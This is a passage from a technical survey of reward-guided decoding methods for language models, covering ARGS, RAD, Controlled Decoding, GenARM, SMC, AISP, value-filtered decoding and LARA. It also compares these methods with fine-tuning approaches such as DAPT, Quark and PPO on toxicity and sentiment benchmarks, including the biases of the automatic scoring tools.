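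PARGS clearly beat ARGS on summaries, but its lead on UltraFeedback was small. Best-of-10, which scores only complete responses, did about as well as PARGS on summaries and much better on UltraFeedback. It also beat PARGS on HH-RLHF dialogues with Llama 2 7B, with an average reward of 0.17 compared with −0.88.

Extra training may explain part of PARGS's lead over ARGS. For the summaries, Rashid and colleagues trained an existing reward model for another epoch on prefixes. PARGS reached an average reward of only 1.64, about the same as ARGS, when there were as many prefixes as complete responses, and 2.32 when there were 1.5 times as many. Learning to score prefixes apparently takes a lot of data.

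They estimate that scoring ten candidates per token adds 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT-2 Large, but only 0.47 times for Llama 2 7B, because the reward model is much smaller than Llama. Best-of-10 adds nine times the base model's computation, whatever the model's size. The estimate counts only one new token per candidate. But their reward model, DeBERTa, reads text in both directions, so a standard implementation has to process the whole text again for every candidate. The real overhead is therefore probably higher.

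### Left-to-right reward models and learned values

Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD), which Deng and Raffel proposed in 2023, reduces this computation by using a left-to-right reward model. The model's internal state for each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so RAD can cache the prefix's states once and reuse them for every candidate. With a 500-token prefix and 20 candidates, the reward model processes 20 new tokens per step instead of about 10,000.

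RAD trains the reward model with a squared loss on every prefix. Apart from the weights for different lengths, the loss for a text with a known score $r$ is

$$\sum_t \big(r_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r\big)^2$$

In RAD, as in FUDGE, the best prediction for a prefix is an average of the scores of the training texts that begin with it. During decoding, the program adds each candidate token's weighted prediction to its logit and samples from the result. Rashid and colleagues group RAD with ARGS in one passage, but their theorem does not cover a loss like RAD's, which includes every prefix. The practical difference from PARGS is that RAD needs a numerical score for each training text, while PARGS learns directly from comparisons.

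RAD averages over the texts in its training set. Controlled Decoding, the 2023 method that defines the value of a prefix as its average reward, averages over what the base model itself would write. The developer generates responses with the base model, scores them with an ordinary reward model and trains a value function $V_\theta$ on their prefixes:

$$\sum_t \big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y)\big)^2, \qquad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)$$

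This version is called CD-FUDGE. A second version, CD-Q, replaces the final reward in the loss with the average value one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the response. This trains successive values to be consistent, which limits the build-up of errors. In both versions, the reward model scores only complete responses, which avoids the partial-response problem. However, Rashid and colleagues point out that each new base model requires new samples and a new value function.

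The program can use $V_\theta$ token by token, multiplying each candidate's probability by $\exp(w V_\theta)$. It can also sample several blocks of tokens from the unmodified base model and keep the block with the highest value, which requires less frequent comparisons. If each block is a complete response, the block method is best-of-N.

The evidence on Controlled Decoding is mixed. CD-FUDGE scored below ARGS in both of Rashid and colleagues' tests in the table. In Chittepu and colleagues' safety tests, CD-Q did better than the other two token-level methods, ARGS and PARGS, which they attribute to its forecast of future reward. They had to write their own implementation of CD-Q. The two teams also used different models, data and versions of Controlled Decoding, so neither result shows which method is better in general.

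### Why average reward steers too hard

Guidance by average reward can rank tokens differently from the exact value function, which is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Even when the rankings agree, the strength of the guidance can be badly wrong. In the two-token example, token A leads to a good ending with probability 0.1 and token B with probability 0.8. Let a good ending earn 1 and a bad one 0, with $\beta = 0.1$. The exact rule starts with A 16% of the time, because later steering will bring most texts that start with A to a good ending. Guidance by average reward multiplies B's odds by $e^{(0.8-0.1)/0.1}$, or about 1,100, so it starts with A only 0.1% of the time.

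Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, describe this guidance as solving a one-step problem. It maximises the average value of the next token minus a penalty for the KL divergence at that token, without accounting for steering at later tokens.

### GenARM: a reward model that is a language model

GenARM, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, uses a language model $\pi_r$ as the reward model and defines the reward as the log-probability it gives the response:

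$$r(x, y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The developer trains $\pi_r$ by putting this sum into the Bradley–Terry loss, with a scale factor $\beta_r$:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta_r \sum_t \log \pi_r(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) - \beta_r \sum_t \log \pi_r(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\Big)$$

One pass of $\pi_r$ then scores the whole vocabulary, as in GeDi. The program multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales:

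$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})\; \pi_r(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{w}$$

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, apply the same loss and decoding rule to models that answer questions about images. They note that training $\pi_r$ requires no particular base model, whereas DPO defines its reward relative to one. A small reward model can therefore guide several larger models. If the vocabularies differ, their method transfers probabilities for the most likely tokens by decoding each one and encoding it again. This can't fully solve the mismatch when one model splits a word that the other keeps whole.

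To build their preference data, they asked the base model about several altered copies of an image, had it merge its answers, and treated the merged answer as better than its answer about the original image. A 1.5-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs improved the 2023 LLaVA 1.5 models by up to 8.6% on MMVet, a general test, and 6.7% on POPE, a test for invented objects. Training took 0.4 hours, compared with 2.9 for Critic-V, a method that gives feedback on whole responses. Because the gains are measured against the unsteered model, it is unclear how much comes from the token-level reward and how much from the merged answers.

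GenARM's expressiveness theorem is that for any ordinary reward model, some $\pi_r$ can guide the base model to the same target distribution. Chen and colleagues state the same result for their version. It holds because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the target unchanged, so one can choose the constant that makes the values of $e^{r}$ add up to 1. These values are then probabilities of whole responses, which the product rule splits into next-token probabilities.

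This guarantees that a suitable $\pi_r$ exists, but training on a limited set of comparisons may not find it, and a small network may be unable to represent it. Even a perfect fit to the rewards does not make token-by-token decoding exact. The two-token example, again with rewards of 1 and 0 but now with $\beta = 0.5$, shows why. Each first token leads to one good text and one bad text, so the $\pi_r$ that reproduces the rewards starts with A or B equally often and gives no guidance at the first step. A keeps its base probability of 60%, whereas its probability in the target is 29%. Guidance at the second step still works, so 66% of texts are good, compared with 82% under the target.

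A different $\pi_r$, which starts with A 34% of the time, makes the decoding rule match the target exactly. But the sum of its log-probabilities gives the good text that starts with B a higher reward than the equally good text that starts with A, which contradicts the preferences. This second $\pi_r$ differs from the first, which represents the reward correctly, because steering also depends on how often the base model will reach a good ending. Comparisons of finished responses contain no information about that.

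### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) corrects imperfect guidance by keeping several partial texts at once. At each step, the program extends every text by one token, drawn from some distribution $q$, which can be the base model or a steered version of it. It then gives each text the weight

$$\frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})} \cdot \frac{\psi(x, y_{<t}, v)}{\psi(x, y_{<t})}$$

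where $\psi$ is an estimate of the exponentiated value of a prefix. The first fraction corrects for having drawn the token from $q$ instead of the base model. The second rewards texts whose prospects have improved. The program then resamples: it draws a new set of texts in proportion to the weights, so promising texts get copies and poor ones tend to disappear. When a text is finished, its actual $\exp(r/\beta)$ replaces the estimate.

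The correction works even with the misleading classifier from the two-token example, which scored A at 0.7 and B at 0.3. Suppose the program keeps 1,000 texts and draws from the base model:

| Stage | Texts starting with A | Texts starting with B |
|---|---|---|
| After the first token | 600 | 400 |
| After resampling by classifier score | 778 | 222 |
| Good endings among them | 78 | 178 |
| Total weight of the good endings, divided by the earlier score | 111 | 593 |

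The final resampling draws texts with A 16% of the time, as the exact rule does. Dividing by the classifier's earlier score removes that score's influence.

This relies on enough texts. With only four, there is a 42% chance that every text starts with A after the first resampling, and later weights cannot bring B back. A better $\psi$ makes such losses less likely. If $\psi$ is exact and the program draws tokens by the exact rule, every weight is 1 and resampling is unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 method, twisted SMC, therefore trains a function for each position to approximate the exact values. Rashid and colleagues note that its main application was to estimate the normalising constant $Z(x)$, not to generate better responses. Maintaining 1,000 texts takes about 1,000 times as much computation as writing one, although the program can extend them in parallel.

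### Importance sampling before the logits

Kanai and colleagues apply the same kind of reweighting to complete responses, so the reward model never scores a partial response. Their method, adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP), adds random noise to the pre-logit, the last hidden state before the base model computes its logits. It draws a separate noise vector for each position in the response and always picks the most probable token there.

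In each round, AISP generates 32 responses with different noise and scores them. It then averages the noise vectors, giving more weight to those that led to higher rewards, and centres the next round's noise on that average. In the first round, the weights are proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ and three responses scoring 1, 2 and 4, the weights are 4%, 11% and 84%. Later rounds also include a penalty that keeps the noise from drifting too far from zero. After 32 rounds, AISP returns the best of all 1,024 responses. With one round and $\lambda$ close to zero, it becomes best-of-32, except that it uses noise vectors to vary the responses.

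It requires no training, but the program averages the vectors for position 50 across responses that may have nothing in common by that point, so a vector that helped one sentence may not help another.

Kanai and colleagues tested AISP on Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B and Gemma 3 4B. AISP had a higher average reward than best-of-1,024 with nucleus sampling in all twelve combinations. The gap was largest on the Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) dataset, where Llama 3 scored −1.39 with AISP and −2.38 with best-of-1,024. ARGS scored −3.94 there, and RE-Control, a gradient-based method that trains a value function on hidden states, scored −9.28.

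GPT-4's judgments only partly matched the higher rewards. On SHP, GPT-4 preferred AISP to best-of-1,024 in all six combinations, by 51.3% to 42.0% in the Llama case above but by only one point in another. On HH-RLHF, AISP tied or narrowly lost in three of the six. Both methods pick the response with the highest reward, so AISP can gain reward by finding responses that the reward model overrates.

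Generating a round of 32 responses of 128 tokens took 7.75 seconds on an A100 graphics card, against 7.68 for ordinary sampling, so the averaging adds almost no time. But the rounds must run one after another, so 32 rounds take about four minutes per prompt. Processing several prompts together, with fewer samples for each, uses the hardware more fully and shortens the average time per prompt.

### Intervening only when a response is likely to fail

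Most guidance changes the probabilities at every step, even when the base model would have written a good answer anyway. Einbinder and colleagues developed value-filtered decoding to avoid changing such answers. Their value function $V$ is the probability that the base model will finish the response safely. The filter removes tokens with a value below a threshold $c$ and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

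Suppose a user asks how to clean an oven, and "Mix" often leads to a dangerous combination of chemicals:

| Next token | Base | Chance of a safe ending | Filter, c = 0.5 | Exponential weighting, w = 2 | Exponential weighting, w = 10 | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 50% | 0.95 | 62.5% | 61.3% | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Start | 30% | 0.90 | 37.5% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Mix | 20% | 0.20 | 0 | 5.5% | under 0.1% | 5.1% |

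The filter keeps "Use" and "Start" in their original proportions. Exponential weighting needs a high weight to suppress "Mix", which also shifts probability between "Use" and "Start", even though they are almost equally safe. The filter also departs from the target distribution, because it removes "Mix", while the exact rule keeps it for the safe answers that begin with it.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that the filter never makes responses less safe than the base model's on average, provided the values are exact. They also bound how often it interferes with a response that would have been safe anyway. For a prompt that the base model answers safely with probability $p$, the bound is

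$$\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3$, this bound is 4.8%. The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V)/V$, as the response grows. These odds start at 1 to 9, and the filter intervenes when they exceed 7 to 3, which is 21 times higher. Among responses that end safely, the odds have no tendency to rise or fall on average. Ville's inequality implies that such a quantity has at most a 1-in-21 chance of ever growing 21-fold. For a prompt with $p = 0.5$, the bound at the same threshold is 43%, so the bound is weak when the base model often produces unsafe responses.

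In practice, $V$ can only be estimated. Einbinder and colleagues do this by training a small network on the base model's hidden states to predict whether the response will be safe. They use held-out safe responses to set a threshold at which the filter interrupts at most a chosen share of safe responses. In their tests, the actual share stayed close to the chosen one. To generate a token, the program draws a batch of candidates from the base model and takes the first that passes the threshold, or the one with the highest estimated value if none does.

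They compared the filter with ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS (a rejection-sampling method), giving all four the same value estimates. The base models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. At similar levels of safety, the filter's responses stayed closest to the base model's, and their helpfulness was similar or slightly better. They describe ARGS as adding the value to the token's probability instead of its log-probability, so this baseline may behave differently from the original.

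They also added noise to the value estimates to test robustness. The figures are shares of responses that an AI judge rated harmless, and the heaviest noise had twice the standard deviation of the estimates themselves:

| Dataset | Base model | Filter, no noise | Filter, heaviest noise | Controlled Decoding, no noise | Controlled Decoding, heaviest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
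| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The filter was safer than Controlled Decoding in 14 of the 15 settings tested, but this is weak evidence that it tolerates errors better. Controlled Decoding ran with a guidance weight of 0.2, the lowest in the paper's range. Since values lie between 0 and 1, that weight can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%, so neither good nor bad estimates could have much effect. On PKU-SafeRLHF, noise lowered the filter's score by six points but did not lower Controlled Decoding's.

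### Setting a price on harm

A safety filter needs a threshold, but a program that guides by both helpfulness and safety also has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Developers usually set this balance by hand. Chittepu and colleagues calculate it. Their method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), uses a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm, and combines them as

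$$r_\lambda(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, c(x, y)$$

The developer sets a limit $\tau$ on the average cost, and LARA looks for the multiplier $\lambda$ that gives the best objective within that limit. Suppose the base model writes two responses to a prompt equally often. A risky one has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and a cautious one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0. With $\beta = 1$ and no penalty, the target distribution picks the risky response 73% of the time. Lowering the average cost to 0.25 requires a $\lambda$ of 2.1. A value of 5 would nearly eliminate the risky response, but it would lose more reward than the limit requires. Because the limit applies to the average, a quarter of the responses are still risky at the correct $\lambda$.

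LARA uses the base model to generate several responses to each real prompt, scores them once, and reweights them for different values of $\lambda$. The average cost never increases as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search finds the right value quickly. The calculation assumes sampling from the target distribution over whole responses, so token-level methods can use the combined score but may not meet the cost limit.

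Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B with prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful requests. With best-of-N, the average cost met the limit at the calculated multiplier, which was 0.6 for Llama. Lower multipliers pushed the cost over the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

They then used the same combined score in ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q. On 1,024 prompts, separate reward and cost models rated all three less helpful but also less harmful than the unsteered Llama model, and best-of-N had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any decoding method. GPT-4o-mini, as a second judge, rated CD-Q much higher but still rated ARGS and PARGS as unhelpful.

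In best-of-N, changing $\lambda$ had a large effect on the reward and cost models' scores but almost none on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to conflate helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That explanation is plausible, but $\lambda$ may also have changed features of the responses that affect the reward and cost models' scores more than an independent reader's judgment. Human ratings of the same responses would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

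## Sentiment and toxicity: guided decoding compared with fine-tuning

The PPLM and FUDGE papers tested guided decoding against weak fine-tuned models. In 2021, Liu and colleagues ran a broader comparison to evaluate DExperts. For toxicity, every method started from GPT-2 Large and generated 25 continuations per prompt, using non-toxic prompts from the same set of 10,000. Later papers copied many of its results.

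### The 2021 toxicity test

The main fine-tuned model came from domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), which continues ordinary language-model training on the desired kind of text. Liu and colleagues used the Perspective API to score OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and trained GPT-2 on the least toxic 2%, about 63 million tokens. They also tested the DExperts expert alone, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 92 million tokens of non-toxic comments.

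| Method | Openings with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 openings only) | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| DAPT on clean web pages | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

DExperts was far less toxic than DAPT at nearly the same perplexity. GeDi was also less toxic than DAPT, but its perplexity was almost twice as high.

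PPLM ran on a tenth of the openings because each 20-token continuation took 25 seconds. Its poor result may reflect its settings, which Liu and colleagues chose after trials on only 20 openings. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reprints figures from the study that introduced RealToxicityPrompts, where PPLM cut the share of such openings from 48% to 17%. On Welbl and colleagues' own model, PPLM cut it from 44% to 25%.

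The comparison between DExperts and DAPT also mixes two differences. DAPT changes the weights and learns only from clean text, while DExperts leaves the weights unchanged and also learns from toxic comments. The toxic examples make a large difference, as 46.4% of openings had a toxic continuation with the clean expert alone, compared with 19.1% with only the toxic anti-expert. A training method that also learned from toxic text might therefore do much better than DAPT.

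DExperts also requires training. Fine-tuning the two large experts took about 16 hours on one graphics card, and the small pair took about three hours.

Liu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of single continuations from 120 openings, with three workers per pair. Against each rival, the workers more often judged DExperts the less toxic of the two. The margin over plain GPT-2 was 10 percentage points, and the workers found the two equally fluent. That margin is smaller than the fall from 52% to 13% in the automatic measure, but the automatic measure counts an opening if any of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every opening carried the same risk, those figures would correspond to about 3% and 0.5% of single continuations, so most pairs probably contained nothing clearly toxic to compare.

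### Steering against the opening

To test sentiment control, Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to generate 25 continuations for each of 100,000 openings from web text. They kept 5,000 neutral openings (12 or 13 positive continuations), 2,500 negative openings (all 25 negative) and 2,500 positive openings (at least 24 positive). The methods then had to steer toward a given sentiment, including after openings that had led to the opposite sentiment.

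The table gives the share of positive continuations. Higher is better for positive steering, and lower is better for negative steering.

| Method | Steered positive, neutral openings | Steered positive, negative openings | Perplexity, steered positive | Steered negative, positive openings | Perplexity, steered negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 | 99.1% | 29.3 |
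| PPLM (a tenth of the openings) | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 | 89.7% | 181.8 |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% | 43.8 | 79.1% | 35.9 |
| DAPT | 77.2% | 14.2% | 30.5 | 87.4% | 32.9 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 | 39.6% | 84.1 |
| DExperts, large experts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 | 36.0% | 45.9 |
| Film-review expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 | 61.7% | 65.1 |

DAPT reached 77% after neutral openings, not far behind the guided methods, but only 14% after negative ones. Its training on positive web pages made positive text more likely in general, but such pages probably contain few passages that start negative and turn positive, so a negative opening still usually led to a negative continuation. DExperts applies its contrast at every token with a guidance weight of 3.2, which can outweigh the base model's tendency to stay consistent with the opening.

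Even so, DExperts failed after nearly two thirds of the negative openings. One likely reason is that it chooses only among tokens in the base model's nucleus. When all 25 of GPT-2's continuations of an opening are negative, the words that could make the text positive may lie outside that set. The continuations are also only 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for a change of tone.

The film-review expert had the highest success rate at turning negative openings positive. According to Liu and colleagues, it tends to steer every text toward films, which raises its perplexity. It can therefore get away from a negative opening by changing the subject. The expert did much worse than DExperts at turning positive openings negative, so these results do not show that fine-tuning on a few thousand reviews controls sentiment reliably.

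GPT-2's score of zero is partly a result of how the openings were selected. An opening that leads to positive text 5% of the time has a 28% chance of producing 25 negative continuations in a row. Fresh samples from GPT-2 would probably include a few positive ones, so small scores such as PPLM's 8.7% overstate the effect of steering.

Crowdworkers mostly confirmed the ranking. When the task was to turn positive openings negative, they preferred DExperts to GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM on sentiment in 62–78% of comparisons. GeDi came close on sentiment, but its continuations were much less fluent and relevant. Liu and colleagues suggest that turning a positive opening negative is easier than the reverse, although readers may find the sudden negativity odd. Such a turn can get a full sentiment score whether or not it makes sense.

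### Fine-tuning with a reward: Quark and PPO

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, tested a stronger kind of fine-tuning on the same benchmark. Their method learns from scores for the model's own text, so it can learn what to avoid as well as what to imitate. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes continuations of training openings, and a reward function scores them.
2. The program sorts all the texts collected so far into five equal groups by reward and puts a special token for the group in front of each text.
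3. The model trains on texts from every group with the ordinary language-model loss, plus a penalty on KL divergence from the original model.

To generate text, the program supplies the token for the highest-reward group. This resembles CTRL's control codes, except that the tokens stand for levels of reward and the training texts improve along with the model. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 with PPO and tested every method on a second set of openings, taken from creative-writing prompts.

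| Method | Toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic, creative writing | Perplexity relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 61.0% | 1.00 |
| DAPT | 36.0% | 36.3% | 1.23 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 5.0% | 2.36 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 15.6% | 1.27 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 4.8% | 1.26 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% | 1.10 |

The toxicity columns again give the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. The last column, for RealToxicityPrompts, divides each perplexity by the GPT-2 value from the same paper. The raw perplexities are not comparable because Lu and colleagues list GPT-2 at 11.3 but copy the decoding methods' figures from the 2021 paper, where GPT-2 scored 25.5. Comparing them directly would make DExperts appear to nearly triple perplexity, when the increase in the 2021 paper was 27%.

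Fine-tuning outperformed guided decoding on these automatic scores. Quark and PPO produced much less toxic text than DExperts, and Quark also had a smaller relative increase in perplexity. Quark's text was slightly less varied, with a Dist-2 of 0.80 compared with 0.84 for DExperts.

Reward-based training also did better than guided decoding on sentiment, and its advantage was largest when the target sentiment was the opposite of the opening's. After negative openings, Quark produced 46.6% positive continuations and PPO 43.1%, compared with 36.4% for DExperts. Quark raised perplexity by 27% over GPT-2, and DExperts raised it by 57%. (Quark's table lists DExperts' perplexity as 25.83 instead of the original 45.83, apparently a copying error.) After neutral openings, the three methods were within a percentage point of each other.

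Human raters saw a smaller difference in toxicity. On RealToxicityPrompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic than DExperts' in 14% of comparisons and more toxic in 10%. Against both PPO and DAPT, the figures were 12% each way, even though DAPT's automatic toxicity figure was ten times Quark's. Quark had clearer leads over DExperts on the creative-writing openings (16% to 7%) and when raters compared text steered toward positive sentiment (32% to 18%). The paper's claim that people found Quark less toxic than every other method does not hold for the main test.

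An ablation shows that Quark did so much better than DAPT because it trained on new texts from the improving model. When the training texts came only from the original GPT-2, 18.3% of validation openings still had a toxic continuation, compared with 3.5% when the new texts were included. Training on the highest-reward group alone lowered the figure to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and Dist-2 fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Fine-tuning that pushes an attribute too far can therefore reduce fluency and diversity, as a high guidance weight can in guided decoding.

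### When the guide and the judge agree

Quark and PPO were trained on rewards from the same systems that later scored their outputs: the Perspective API for toxicity and a public sentiment classifier for sentiment. They could therefore learn the quirks of those systems directly. The test on creative-writing openings changed the prompts but kept the same scoring system. Human ratings are the only independent check in that experiment, and they show a much smaller advantage for Quark than the automatic scores do.

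The other methods also overlapped with the judges. DAPT was trained on pages selected by Perspective as clean, or by the sentiment classifier as positive or negative. DExperts learned toxicity from a dataset released by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective. Its sentiment experts and the sentiment judge were both trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film reviews. CTRL was trained on Amazon reviews. If the guide and the judge both treat a harmless word as toxic, avoiding that word raises the score without improving the text.

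Perspective's scores also changed over time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored old texts with a newer version of Perspective. The number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The average maximum toxicity measured for one detoxification method fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of its publication.

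This affects the Quark comparison because Lu and colleagues scored their own models between January and May 2022 but copied the 2021 scores for the decoding methods on RealToxicityPrompts. Newer versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores, so part of the gap may come from the date of scoring. The size of that part is unknown because Pozzobon and colleagues did their rescoring in 2023. The 2021 ranking is more reliable, since most methods kept nearly the same relative positions when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published outputs behind it, though DAPT looked somewhat better.

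Perplexity has a similar problem. The scoring model was GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the base model, so text that GPT-2 would be likely to write gets a better score. A good sentence that turns a gloomy opening around will get a worse one. Averages can also hide how often the text fails. Liu and colleagues attribute PPLM's average perplexity of 142 to a few continuations with extremely high values, which is a different fault from mildly awkward text throughout.

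### Automatic toxicity and human judgement

Welbl and colleagues tested how far automatic scores can be trusted after strong detoxification. They compared PPLM with two simpler methods on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. In one, they retrained the model from scratch on only the 22% of documents that Perspective scored as least toxic. In the other, they generated up to four continuations and stopped as soon as a separate classifier gave one a very low toxicity score. If none scored that low, they kept the one with the lowest score.

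| Method | Toxic, non-toxic openings | Toxic, toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Retrained on filtered data | 17% | 41% |
| Filtering up to four samples | 5% | 31% |
| Retrained and filtered | 1% | 8% |

Filtering finished texts worked better than either PPLM or retraining and needed at most four samples per reply. It also combined well with retraining. The comparison did not include fine-tuning an existing model, but it shows that a guided decoding method needs to beat both simple filtering and a trained model.

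Human raters then labelled 300 continuations per method, with at least three raters for each. Their labels also showed that all the interventions reduced toxicity. But after strong detoxification, most continuations that Perspective still scored as very likely to be toxic seemed harmless to the raters. Among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, the average human score fell almost to zero as detoxification got stronger, while Perspective's average stayed around 0.85 (DeepMind, 2021). In the most heavily filtered model's output, 30.2% of continuations with a Perspective score above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

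As toxicity falls, false positives therefore make up a growing share of the text still flagged as toxic. Once a method scores 3% or 4%, a further reduction may only mean that it avoids harmless words more often. This is a reason to be cautious about the gap between Quark and PPO, and about part of the gap between those two and DExperts.

Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. The raters' agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Short continuations are harder to judge because stopping after 20 tokens can leave too little context, or cut a word so that its first letters look like an insult. Agreement between Perspective and people tended to improve with longer text.

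Quality measures also gave conflicting results. The retrained model predicted ordinary text only about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters, and its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Yet raters saw little difference in grammar, clarity or consistency with the opening. People reading short samples may not notice a loss of ability that shows up in a prediction test.

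### Text by and about minorities

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, examined whom detoxification harms. They applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and filtering to GPT-2 Medium and measured how well the steered models predicted human-written tweets. Some tweets mentioned minority identities, and others were in African-American English, paired with versions of the same content in what the paper calls White-Aligned English. All these tweets were non-toxic according to Perspective.

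PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minorities. As GeDi's guidance weight increased, perplexity on African-American English rose from about three times that on White-Aligned English without guidance to nearly 400 times at the strongest setting shown. Xu and colleagues had to lower GeDi's weight from 30 to 0.3 for the main comparison because the usual setting made perplexity almost infinite.

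This result is compatible with GeDi's perplexity of 60 in the 2021 toxicity test. That perplexity measured how predictable GeDi's own text was to another model, whereas the new test measures how much probability the steered model still gives to sentences that people wrote. A method can produce acceptable sentences while giving almost no probability to many other ordinary ones.

Fine-tuning has the same weakness, since DAPT also lost more of its ability to predict the minority-related tweets. However, it was the only method that crowdworkers did not rate as less fluent than plain GPT-2. For all four methods, quality was lower after openings in African-American English. Raters preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often after these openings as after White-Aligned ones.

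This bias comes from the training labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mark it as toxic, and abusive text often mentions the groups it targets. A model trained on these labels learns to associate the dialect and the group names with toxicity, so it is biased whether the developer uses it to guide decoding or to select training text. Lowering the guidance weight reduces the bias but also weakens the detoxification.

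Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in their retrained models, where prediction worsened more for text about women than for text about men, and more for African-American English than for White-Aligned English. Perspective's toxicity scores were also biased. After detoxification, Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of African-American English openings and 14% of White-Aligned ones, although human raters found similar levels of toxicity for the two dialects.

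They also prove that a small rise in prediction loss does not rule out serious bias. Suppose a filter accepts every text with probability at least $\epsilon$. For a text of $n$ tokens, the loss per token can then rise by at most

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln \epsilon$$

A filter could remove nearly all text about women while barely changing average loss. If it accepts only 1% of texts about women but accepts all other texts, the loss on a 100-token text about a woman rises by at most 0.046. That is just over 1% of the original model's loss on sentences about actresses, which was 3.41. Developers can detect this removal only by checking what the steered model writes about each group.

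### Comparisons since 2025

Few studies directly compare guided decoding with fine-tuning on current models. Most comparisons published in 2025 use GPT-2 or models released from 2022 to 2024 with up to 7 billion parameters, and none of the results below comes from a frontier model.

*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists toxic continuations from GPT-2 Large for 1.6% of openings with TRACE, the hidden Markov method from Weng and colleagues, 1.5% with the paper's own neural version of TRACE, and 2.6% with DPO. These scores put guided decoding ahead of fine-tuning again, but they may not be comparable. The same table lists unsteered GPT-2 at 25.4%, half its 2021 score, yet repeats the old figures for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, so PPLM appears to double toxicity. If the DPO score also dates from the older version of Perspective, DPO reduced GPT-2's toxicity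 by 95% and TRACE by 94%, which is no real difference.

Rescoring all the outputs together would settle the matter, but Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. After that date, researchers will have to score old and new outputs with a different tool, and papers that published only scores will be hard to compare with later work. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a lesson about the field's measurement infrastructure in *Bye Bye Perspective API*.

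*UniDetox* (2025) compares fine-tuning with DExperts on several base models. Its method, which trains a model on detoxifying text derived from GPT-2 XL, gave the best detoxification on OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B without separate tuning for each. DExperts did poorly on OPT and better on Falcon and LLaMA2. A guidance setting that works on one base model may therefore need adjustment on another.

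Fine-tuning need not hurt fluency much either. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reduces toxicity during further training by using influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model's behaviour. Across models including the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, perplexity rose by at most 0.5% and prediction accuracy fell by at most 1.4%. The drawback is that a large reduction in toxicity took about 400 million tokens of training.

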